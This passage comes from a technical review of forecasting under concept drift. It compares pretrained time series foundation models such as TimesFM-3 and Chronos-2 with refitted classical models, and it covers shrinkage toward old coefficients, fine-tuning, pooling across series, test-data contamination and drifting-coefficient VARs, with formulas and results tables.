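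These methods help only if the next mean is predictable from the window. Berthelier and colleagues tried a simpler correction, a learned shift between the window and the forecast period for each group of series. It reduced the error by 15% on simulated data with a constant shift but did not work on real data, where the shift kept changing. *NoRIN* (2026) points out that normalizing by subtracting and dividing cannot change the shape of a distribution. If sales become more skewed after a change, for example, they stay skewed after normalization.

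### Large pretrained models

Normalization could not correct for the reversed relation between temperature and load, but the input window contained the evidence needed to correct the forecast, since every past day pairs a temperature with a load. A network can use these pairs if it has learned from many series with different relations. Time series foundation models are based on this idea. Developers train them once on a large collection of series, and forecasters then apply them "zero-shot", without fitting anything to the new series.

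Google released TimesFM-3 on 31 August 2026. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) reports that it has 330 million parameters, was trained on more than a trillion observations, and can read the last 15,360 observations of a series. It also normalizes its input with a version of RevIN. Amazon's Chronos-2 has 120 million parameters and reads up to 8,192 observations, or about 11 months of hourly data (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026, *Chronos-2*). It also accepts related series and inputs whose future values the forecaster knows, such as planned promotions. In one example, a shop closes for a long time. Without other inputs, the model's forecast ranges become very wide. With a variable that records whether the shop is open, the ranges stay narrow and the model forecasts that sales will return on the reopening date.

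Butera, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Time Series Models Need Long Context Windows?*, explain why reading a window can act like estimating parameters. Let $\phi$ be the unknown parameters of the process behind the new series. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}[y_t \mid \text{window}] = \int \mathbb{E}[y_t \mid \text{window}, \phi]\; p(\phi \mid \text{window})\, d\phi$$

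This is an average of the forecasts for every plausible process, each weighted by the probability of that process given the window. A network trained to minimise squared error over many series learns to approximate this average. The network's weights stay fixed, but the implied estimate of $\phi$ changes with every new observation.

Butera and colleagues tested this with two pretrained models, Moirai 2 and Timer-XL. They gave each model the latest 24 observations plus an older stretch that ended two weeks earlier. On most of the four data sets, lengthening the older stretch reduced the error in much the same way as lengthening an unbroken window. The older data were too distant to be of much direct use in predicting the next day, so they probably helped the models identify what kind of series it was.

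### The input window as an estimation window

Butera and colleagues assume that the process generating each series stays the same throughout, so in their theory more history can only help. After the process changes, more history can make forecasts worse, and how much worse depends on the data the network was trained on.

Suppose load falls with temperature in half of the training series and rises with it in the other half, as in the example above, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. If each day's load equals its expected value, each day multiplies the odds in favour of the true relation by $e^2$, or about 7.4. Starting from even odds, its probability is 88% after one day and 98% after two. Now suppose the relation reverses after 20 days. The table shows the probability an ideal forecaster would give the new relation under two assumptions about the training series.

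| Days since the change | Training series never change | Training series reverse with a 2% chance each day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 16% |
| 3 | 0% | 90% |
| 5 | 0% | 98% |
| 20 | 50% | 98% |
| 21 | 88% | 98% |

A network trained only on unchanging series uses all 40 days to infer one relation, like a model fitted to an expanding window. If its input were cut to the last ten days, its forecast would reach even odds after five days instead of 20. The length of the input, or context length, therefore involves the same trade-off as a fitted model's estimation window.

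Shortening the input can make forecasts less accurate even when nothing changes. *When Does Retrieval Help Time-Series Forecasting?* (2026) found that pretrained models did worse when the window was shorter than the cycle in the data, and argues that a larger model could not solve this because the missing values are not in its input. On 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition, with a median history of 281 months, Ebrahim and colleagues found that cutting the input to 48 months raised TimesFM-3's MASE by 3%, and cutting it to 24 months raised it by 13%. The same cuts raised the error of an automatically selected ARIMA model by 9% and 25%. Pretraining evidently makes up for some of the missing history, so a pretrained model loses less accuracy when data from before a break is discarded.

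### Training on simulated change

Developers can prepare a network for change by training it on simulated changes. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes transformers trained on sequences of 30 input–output pairs in which one linear relation switched to another at a random point between the 10th and 20th pair. On 5,000 test sequences with the switch after the 12th pair, a trained network's errors closely matched those of the best possible strategy for this problem, a Bayesian method that averages over all possible switch points.

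Without advance notice of a change, even the best strategy can't avoid the first error. Right after the switch, a network that wasn't given the date made errors almost ten times as large as those of a network given it in advance, and it needed several more observations to recover. A network given the date one step after the change recovered immediately. In another version, the new relation was nearly the opposite of the old one, and a network given the date in advance learned to use the old data with the sign reversed instead of discarding them.

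Dudley and colleagues then gave pretrained models the dates of known events without retraining the models. For infectious diseases in Thailand, adding the time until or since a policy change as an input cut the error by about 25% for forecasts made just before the change. The benefit shrank as data from after the change arrived. Every version of the model also received the expected direction of the change, so the 25% reflects only the value of knowing the date. The dates of US interest rate announcements also improved next-day forecasts of the federal funds rate and of share prices.

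*Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to tables of data. TabPFN is a network that receives an entire training set as input and predicts new cases in a single pass. The drift-resilient version is trained on data from simulated causal models whose parameters are changed over time by a second causal model. The network can therefore learn typical patterns of drift as well as relations between variables. It needs no tuning and runs in seconds on small and medium-sized tables. Its usefulness depends on whether real drift resembles the simulated drift, just as a Kalman filter's depends on its assumed drift ratio.

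Ordinary pretrained models may have learned some of this too. Ebrahim and colleagues note that the artificial series used to train such models include level shifts and trends that change direction.

### Pretrained models against freshly fitted ones

TimesFM-3 leads recent comparisons of pretrained models. *t0* (2026) ranks it first on GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark, and ranks its own best model third, 4% behind TimesFM-3. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) reports errors relative to a seasonal naïve forecast in eight categories on the short-horizon part of that benchmark. They average 0.63 for TimesFM-3, 0.64 for both Toto 2.0 and Chronos-2, 0.66 for Timer-3.5 and 0.72 for Moirai 2.

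The comparison with fitted models is closer. *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (2026) found that pretrained models beat fully trained classical ones on 18 of 30 data sets. Chronos-2 did better in its developers' tests on 100 tasks. Its average improvement over the seasonal naïve forecast was 11.8 percentage points larger than that of CatBoost, the best of the models trained for each task. In a harder test, Ansari and colleagues forecast 110 components of German consumer prices from 2021 to 2025, a period that includes the surge in inflation. Chronos-2 was about as accurate as ARIMA and exponential smoothing when it forecast each component alone, and more accurate for most components when it forecast related ones together.

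Ebrahim and colleagues generated 7,200 series from nine known processes and fitted the classical models to each series just before forecasting it, as if retraining at every forecast origin. They compared methods in 36 combinations of process and series length. TimesFM-3 had the lowest error in 16 of them, and its error was never more than 1.31 times the best method's. Every classical method had an error at least 2.2 times the best method's in at least one combination, mainly when two years of monthly data were too little to fit a seasonal pattern. With four or more years of monthly data, ARIMA's error was 21% to 24% lower than TimesFM-3's on one seasonal process.

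One of the nine processes had a break. Its level drifted slowly ($q = 0.0625$) and jumped by ten noise standard deviations after 70% of the observations. The table shows the MASE for the next 12 periods.

| Observations, and number since the break | TimesFM-3 | Exponential smoothing | ARIMA | Naïve forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24, about 7 | 0.807 | 0.766 | 0.802 | 0.801 |
| 48, about 14 | 0.825 | 0.869 | 0.925 | 0.947 |
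| 96, about 29 | 0.865 | 0.905 | 0.920 | 1.006 |
| 200, about 60 | 0.844 | 0.825 | 0.833 | 0.934 |

The frozen network followed the break about as well as exponential smoothing with newly fitted constants. Its 80% forecast ranges were much better, containing 83% to 89% of outcomes. The classical models treated the jump as noise, so their ranges were about twice as wide and contained at least 97%. However, a jump of ten standard deviations is easy to detect with any method, so the test provides little evidence about breaks that are hard to distinguish from noise.

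*Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (Jetwiriyanon, 2025) tested three older pretrained models on real economic data with breaks. These models also lost accuracy during rapid shocks but recovered faster than classical models.

### Assumptions built into the weights

*CLOUDADV* (2026), which forecasts the load on cloud servers, argues that a zero-shot model needs no retraining trigger because it has no fitted parameters that could become stale. Such a model has no parameters fitted to the series itself, but its pretrained weights still contain assumptions about how series usually behave, and new data in the window may not override them. *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (2025) found that zero-shot accuracy depends heavily on how closely the new data resemble the training data.

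Ebrahim and colleagues found that TimesFM-3 wrongly forecast a decline in series that grow and then level off near 200. With 200 observations, the series had already flattened when the forecasts began, but the model's average forecast fell to 128 over the next 48 periods. Its MASE was 8.37, compared with 1.11 for repeating the last value. Chronos-2 and the previous version of TimesFM also forecast a decline.

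Fine-tuning, or training the pretrained weights further on the forecaster's own data, can correct such assumptions. For river flow in 1,582 German catchments, Chronos-2 with weather inputs but without fine-tuning explained 68% of the variance in the median catchment. After fine-tuning, it matched the 90% explained by a specialised group of networks.

The gains are much less certain elsewhere. In *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, fine-tuning with LoRA, the small weight correction described earlier, improved forecasts on 16 of 30 data sets, but the median gain was only 0.6%. The error fell by more than 5% on three data sets and rose by more than 5% on 11, with the worst results on short series. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026), by contrast, found consistent improvements. Fine-tuning probably works best when the forecaster has many related series that share a relation rare in the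 pretraining data, such as the one between rainfall and river flow. It is probably less useful when the forecaster has only a few observations from after a break.

### Test data in the training set

A pretrained model's test results look too good if its training data included the test data. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) also warns of indirect leakage from related series that cover the same dates. This is a particular problem for tests of drift, because a model trained on other countries' electricity load from 2020 has already learned from the effects of a lockdown, even if French load was not in its training data. According to that study's count, cited by Ebrahim and colleagues, only about 6% of the 401 data sets used to evaluate 22 pretrained models had never appeared in any model's training data.

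The effect on accuracy may be modest. In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) compared American rain gauges whose records were in the training data of the original Chronos models with nearby gauges whose records were not. After adjusting for how hard each record was to forecast, they estimated the benefit of having seen a record at no more than 5.7% of the models' loss. This limit applies to one kind of data and one family of models, which had probably seen each day only about once in training. When they added copies of a series to the training data, most models needed between 8 and 80 exposures to forecast it measurably better. In an earlier experiment that they describe, adding related series from the same dates to a small transformer's training data changed its error by about 12% on average.

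Testing on data from after the training period avoids the problem. Ebrahim and colleagues forecast 101 monthly American economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, using the previous 20 years as input. ARIMA had the lowest average MASE (0.540), but the difference between it and TimesFM-3 (0.607) was not statistically significant. Much of TimesFM-3's error came from a few series in which it extended recent movements, such as the interest rate cuts of 2024, far beyond what followed.

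## What can be learned from few observations after a change

A pretrained model can forecast without being refitted, but most other models have to learn about a change from the data that follow it. The number of observations they need depends on how many parameters the forecaster has to estimate from those data.

| Method | What the new data must determine | What must come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
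| Refitting a regression with k inputs | k coefficients | Nothing |
| Kalman filter for k coefficients | How far each has moved from its old value | The usual size of the drift |
| Coefficients tied to indicators | Nothing | How each indicator moves each coefficient |
| Hypernetwork for the next period | Nothing | How the best parameters followed from earlier periods |
| Reversible normalization | A mean and a standard deviation | All the network's weights |

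Methods that need less new data rely more on the change resembling earlier ones.

### The cost of refitting on new data alone

Suppose a forecaster fits a regression with $k$ coefficients to $n$ independent observations, and the inputs are normally distributed around zero. In units of the noise variance, the expected squared forecast error is

$$\text{MSFE} = 1 + \frac{k}{n-k-1}$$

as long as $n$ is larger than $k+1$. *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) gives a short proof. With ten coefficients and 20 observations, estimation adds 10/9, or 1.11 noise variances. Dividing $k$ by $n$ would suggest only 0.5. The cost is higher because in a short sample some inputs move together by chance, and the data then can't separate their effects.

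Coefficients fitted to 200 observations from before the change add only 10/189, or 0.05, plus the squared bias from being out of date, to the expected squared forecast error. Refitting on the 20 new observations therefore reduces the error only if the squared bias exceeds about 1.06. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, the squared bias is the sum of the squared changes in the coefficients, so a change of about 0.33 in each of the ten would reach that threshold. The standard error of each new estimate is also about 0.33, so, as with a single mean, the two choices perform equally well when the change is about as large as the error in measuring it.

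The table shows how many new observations a forecaster needs before refitting on them alone beats keeping coefficients from 200 old ones.

| Bias from the change | 3 coefficients | 10 coefficients | 30 coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31 | 77 | 140 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 30 | 76 |
| 1 | 7 | 21 | 57 |
| 2 | 6 | 16 | 45 |

Inputs with a different distribution would hardly reduce the error. *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (Mourtada, 2019) proves that the added error for the least favourable coefficients is at least $k/(n-k+1)$, or 0.91 in this example, whatever the distribution of the inputs. No other method can guarantee a lower error than least squares if the true coefficients could be anything. To do better, a forecaster needs some information about their values, and the old coefficients are an obvious source.

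The effect of an input that is usually zero can be much harder to estimate. If a shop holds a sale on one day in ten, there is a 12% chance that 20 new days include no sale at all. The new data then contain no information about the effect of a sale, and the forecaster has to get an estimate from another source.

One remedy is to estimate fewer numbers. For the French lockdown, Obst and colleagues kept the curves in their load model fixed and re-estimated only a multiplier for each effect, so they had to estimate about ten numbers instead of every coefficient behind the curves. A multiplier scales the whole temperature effect, so it can't change the response to mild days without also changing the response to cold days. They therefore also tried adjusting all the coefficients, starting from their old values.

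### Shrinking new estimates toward old ones

The forecaster doesn't have to choose between old and new coefficients. Let $V$ be the error that the new estimates add and $U$ the error that the old ones add, including bias. A mixture with weight $w$ on the new estimates adds $w^2V + (1-w)^2U$. The best weight is $U/(U+V)$, and the added error is then

$$\frac{UV}{U+V}$$

which is always lower than both $U$ and $V$. With ten coefficients, 200 old observations and 20 new ones, the added errors are:

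| Bias from the change | Old coefficients | New coefficients | Best mixture | Weight on new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 1.11 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.11 | 0.24 | 21% |
| 1.06 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 0.56 | 50% |
| 4 | 4.05 | 1.11 | 0.87 | 78% |

Combining old and new helps most when it is hardest to choose between them. The best weight depends on the bias, which the forecaster doesn't know, but a rough guess is often good enough. Equal weights are better than using either alone for any bias between about 0.32 and 3.3.

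Fine-tuning does something similar. Obst, Ghattas and colleagues (2021), in *Transfer Learning for Linear Regression*, start from old regression coefficients and take $s$ gradient steps on the new data, with a learning rate of $\eta$. They prove that the result is

$$\hat{\beta}_s = A^s\,\hat{\beta}_{\text{old}} + (I - A^s)\,\hat{\beta}_{\text{new}}, \qquad A = I - \eta X'X$$

where $X$ contains the new inputs. With uncorrelated inputs, the weight on an old coefficient is $(1-\eta\lambda)^s$, where $\lambda$ is the sum of that input's squared values in the new data. The number of steps therefore controls the shrinkage. If a forecaster keeps going until the coefficients stop changing, fine-tuning gives the same result as refitting on new data alone.

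Unlike a mixture with a single weight, fine-tuning moves each coefficient according to how much the new data reveal about it. Suppose the new data come from a mild spring, so that $\eta\lambda$ is 0.1 for the weekend effect but only 0.005 for the effect of severe cold. After 20 steps, the weekend effect keeps 12% of its old value and the cold effect keeps 90%. This is sensible if the cold effect hasn't changed. If it has, the forecaster will find out next winter. (The formula is exact only for linear models, but fine-tuning a neural network for a few steps also keeps it close to its old weights.)

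In their simulations, the models had 15 coefficients, and the old and new coefficients were 0.25 apart. The number of old observations ranged from 30 to 1,000, and the number of new ones from 30 to 500. Using the old coefficients unchanged beat refitting only when there were few new observations and enough old ones. With ten gradient steps, the old data helped in more cases. With 50 steps, they helped only when there were very few new observations, and otherwise made little difference. The formula above fits this pattern. With 1,000 old observations and a noise variance of 1, the old coefficients should be better until there are about 209 new observations.

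Whether old data help also depends on what the forecaster has to predict. In another test, Obst and colleagues forecast electricity load in one American area, using its own data from September to December and a second area's data from April to September. Fine-tuning generally helped at times of year that the first area's data didn't cover. In the cold months, which those data did cover, a model fitted to them alone was expected to do better. Choosing between the two models day by day was more accurate than always using the area's own model. The number of gradient steps remained hard to choose, because there was too little new data to hold any back for testing.

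Large pretrained models face the same trade-off. *SWIFT* (2026) notes that fine-tuning them can do harm when the examples match the task poorly. Its method fine-tunes the model separately for each forecast, using examples cut from the history of the series being forecast. Soon after a break, most of those examples would come from before it.

### Pooling across series

Other series are a second source of information. If 50 shops each have 20 new observations and share the same ten coefficients, a shared model has 1,000 observations and estimation adds 0.01 to the error, compared with 1.11 for separate models. If the coefficients differ between shops, the shared model's error also includes the squared effect of those differences. Its error is still lower than that of separate models until this effect reaches about 1.1, so pooling can help even when shops differ considerably.

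The 50 shops are worth less if the same weather or holiday affects them all. For estimating a common mean, $M$ series whose noise has a correlation of $\rho$ contain as much information as

$$\frac{M}{1+(M-1)\rho}$$

independent series. With a correlation of 0.3, 50 shops are worth about three.

Pooling can also make forecasts worse when series change in different ways. Suppose each 1% off the price of coffee used to raise sales by 3% in every shop. Rivals then open next to half of the shops, where the effect falls to 1%. A shared model refitted on the new data estimates 2% for every shop. For a 10% discount, it forecasts a 20% rise in sales, but sales will rise by 10% in half of the shops and 30% in the other half. The forecasts are wrong even for the shops where nothing changed. An input that records nearby rivals would fix this, if the forecaster knew to include it.

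Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2024), in *Forecasting with panel data*, compared separate and pooled regressions on house prices in 362 American metropolitan areas and on 187 components of consumer prices. They also tried two compromises. One averages the separate and pooled forecasts. The other, empirical Bayes, shrinks each series' coefficients toward the average across series, and shrinks them more when the series seem alike.

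For house prices, pooling cut the average MSFE by 8%, and separate models were the worst method in more than half of the areas. But when the inputs were near their usual values, separate models did better than pooled ones, presumably because errors in the coefficients then matter less. For consumer prices, separate models were the worst method for 44% of the series and pooled models for 40%. Empirical Bayes beat separate models for 98% of the series and was never the worst. This is strong evidence for partial pooling when series differ from one another, but Pesaran and colleagues assume that each series' coefficients stay constant over time, so their results don't show how well pooling works after a recent break.

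Obst and colleagues describe another lockdown study, which found that training one neural network on the electricity load of several areas together helped make up for the shortage of data. A forecaster can also train a model on pooled data and then fine-tune it on the series to be forecast. *Transfer learning for day-ahead load forecasting* (2023) tests this on European electricity demand, training a model on 26 countries before fine-tuning it on one more. Another version uses only countries with similar demand patterns, which should reduce the harm from pooling series that behave differently.

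### Counting past changes

A hypernetwork that generates the next period's parameters needs no data from after the change, but it has to learn from earlier changes. In HyperGPA, each training example consists of $K$ consecutive periods and the one that follows them. Lee and colleagues keep the last of the $N$ periods for testing, so each series provides $N-1-K$ training examples. Ten yearly periods with $K = 2$ give seven examples, or six after holding back another year to choose the settings, as they do.

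Seven transitions in each of 51 related series give 357 in total, but these are not independent, because a severe flu season usually affects many states in the same year. The formula for correlated shops roughly estimates how many independent examples would provide the same amount of information.

| Correlation between series | Equivalent number of independent transitions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 357 |
| 0.1 | 60 |
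| 0.5 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 8 |

Each transition contains many weekly observations, so the network has plenty of data for learning what flu seasons have in common, but far fewer examples for learning how one season's parameters depend on those of earlier seasons.

Shorter periods give more transitions. Dividing ten years into months, with the same two years of history as input, gives 95 transitions per series. But each month has only about four weekly observations, and many of the changes between months are part of the normal seasonal cycle.

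Rare changes are the hardest to learn. If a kind of break has a 5% chance of occurring each year, seven yearly transitions have a 70% chance of including none. Adding series doesn't help if the break would have affected all of them at once. Simulated breaks can add examples, but only of the kinds that developers thought of.

### When drifting coefficients pay

A VAR with drifting coefficients has more to estimate than one with constant coefficients, and the difference grows with the number of variables. Feldkircher, Gruber and colleagues (2024) tested when drifting coefficients improve forecasts in *Sophisticated and small versus simple and sizeable*. They forecast output growth, inflation and short-term interest rates for the euro area, the United Kingdom and the United States over 80 quarters, ending in 2015 or 2016. Their VARs had two lags and 3, 7 or 15 variables, giving 7, 15 or 31 coefficients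 per equation. All the models had changing volatility, so this comparison isolates the effect of drifting coefficients, unlike several described earlier.

One version let the coefficients drift with little restraint. Two others used priors that shrink both the coefficients and their drift toward zero. One of these, the normal-gamma prior, shrank them more strongly in large models. The researchers judged each model by the probability it assigned to the actual outcomes.

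| Variables | Best model one quarter ahead | Constant coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Drift with the weaker shrinkage prior | Worse than both drifting models with shrinkage |
| 7 | Drift with the normal-gamma prior | Second or third, depending on the economy |
| 15 | Drift with the normal-gamma prior | Close behind, except in the United States |

Drift therefore helped most in small models. Feldkircher and colleagues suggest that drifting coefficients partly make up for missing variables, and so help less in a larger model that includes those variables. This fits the earlier point that much concept drift comes from inputs the modeller left out. The priors in their study also allowed less drift as the number of coefficients grew, so the large drifting models behaved more like models with constant coefficients.

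The advantage of drifting coefficients came largely from the financial crisis of 2008–2009, when every model's forecasts got worse but the best small drifting model's worsened least. In forecasts one year ahead, however, neither the shrinkage priors nor constant coefficients clearly improved on nearly unrestrained drift in models with three or seven variables, and the normal-gamma prior did particularly badly in the crisis. With 15 variables, the priors and constant coefficients all easily beat nearly unrestrained drift. Strong shrinkage protects a large model from fitting noise but slows its response to a real break.

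"Small" here refers to the number of variables, but the records also differed in length. The first forecasts used about 35 quarters of data for the euro area, 59 for the United Kingdom and 147 for the United States. With 31 coefficients per equation, 35 quarters are barely enough to fit a regression, so the euro-area forecasts must have depended heavily on the prior. The United States, with the longest record, was also the only economy where both drifting models with shrinkage clearly beat constant coefficients in the largest VAR. We would expect this if estimating drift takes a lot of data, but the evidence is inconclusive because it comes from only three economies, which differ in many other ways.

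### Few experiments vary the amount of new data

The most direct test would vary the number of observations after the break, keep the old data and the size of the break fixed, and compare refitting, shrinkage, pooling and pretrained models. Such experiments seem to be rare in work from 2025 and 2026. Work on extreme events addresses the same shortage of data. For example, *Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change* (2026) argues that many existing methods need retraining or data from the new conditions, which is often impractical during an extreme event.

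The simulations by Ebrahim and colleagues, described in the previous section, come close to testing this, because the number of observations after the break varied from about 7 to 60. But the series with more new observations also had more old ones, so the results don't separate the two effects. The break was also far larger than the breaks that make it hard to choose between old and new data.

A forecaster whose records include a past break can test how well each method forecasts with few observations after a change. The test gives each method only the first 10 observations after the break, then the first 20, and so on, and scores the forecasts on what followed. Results from one break may not apply to the next, which may be of a different kind.
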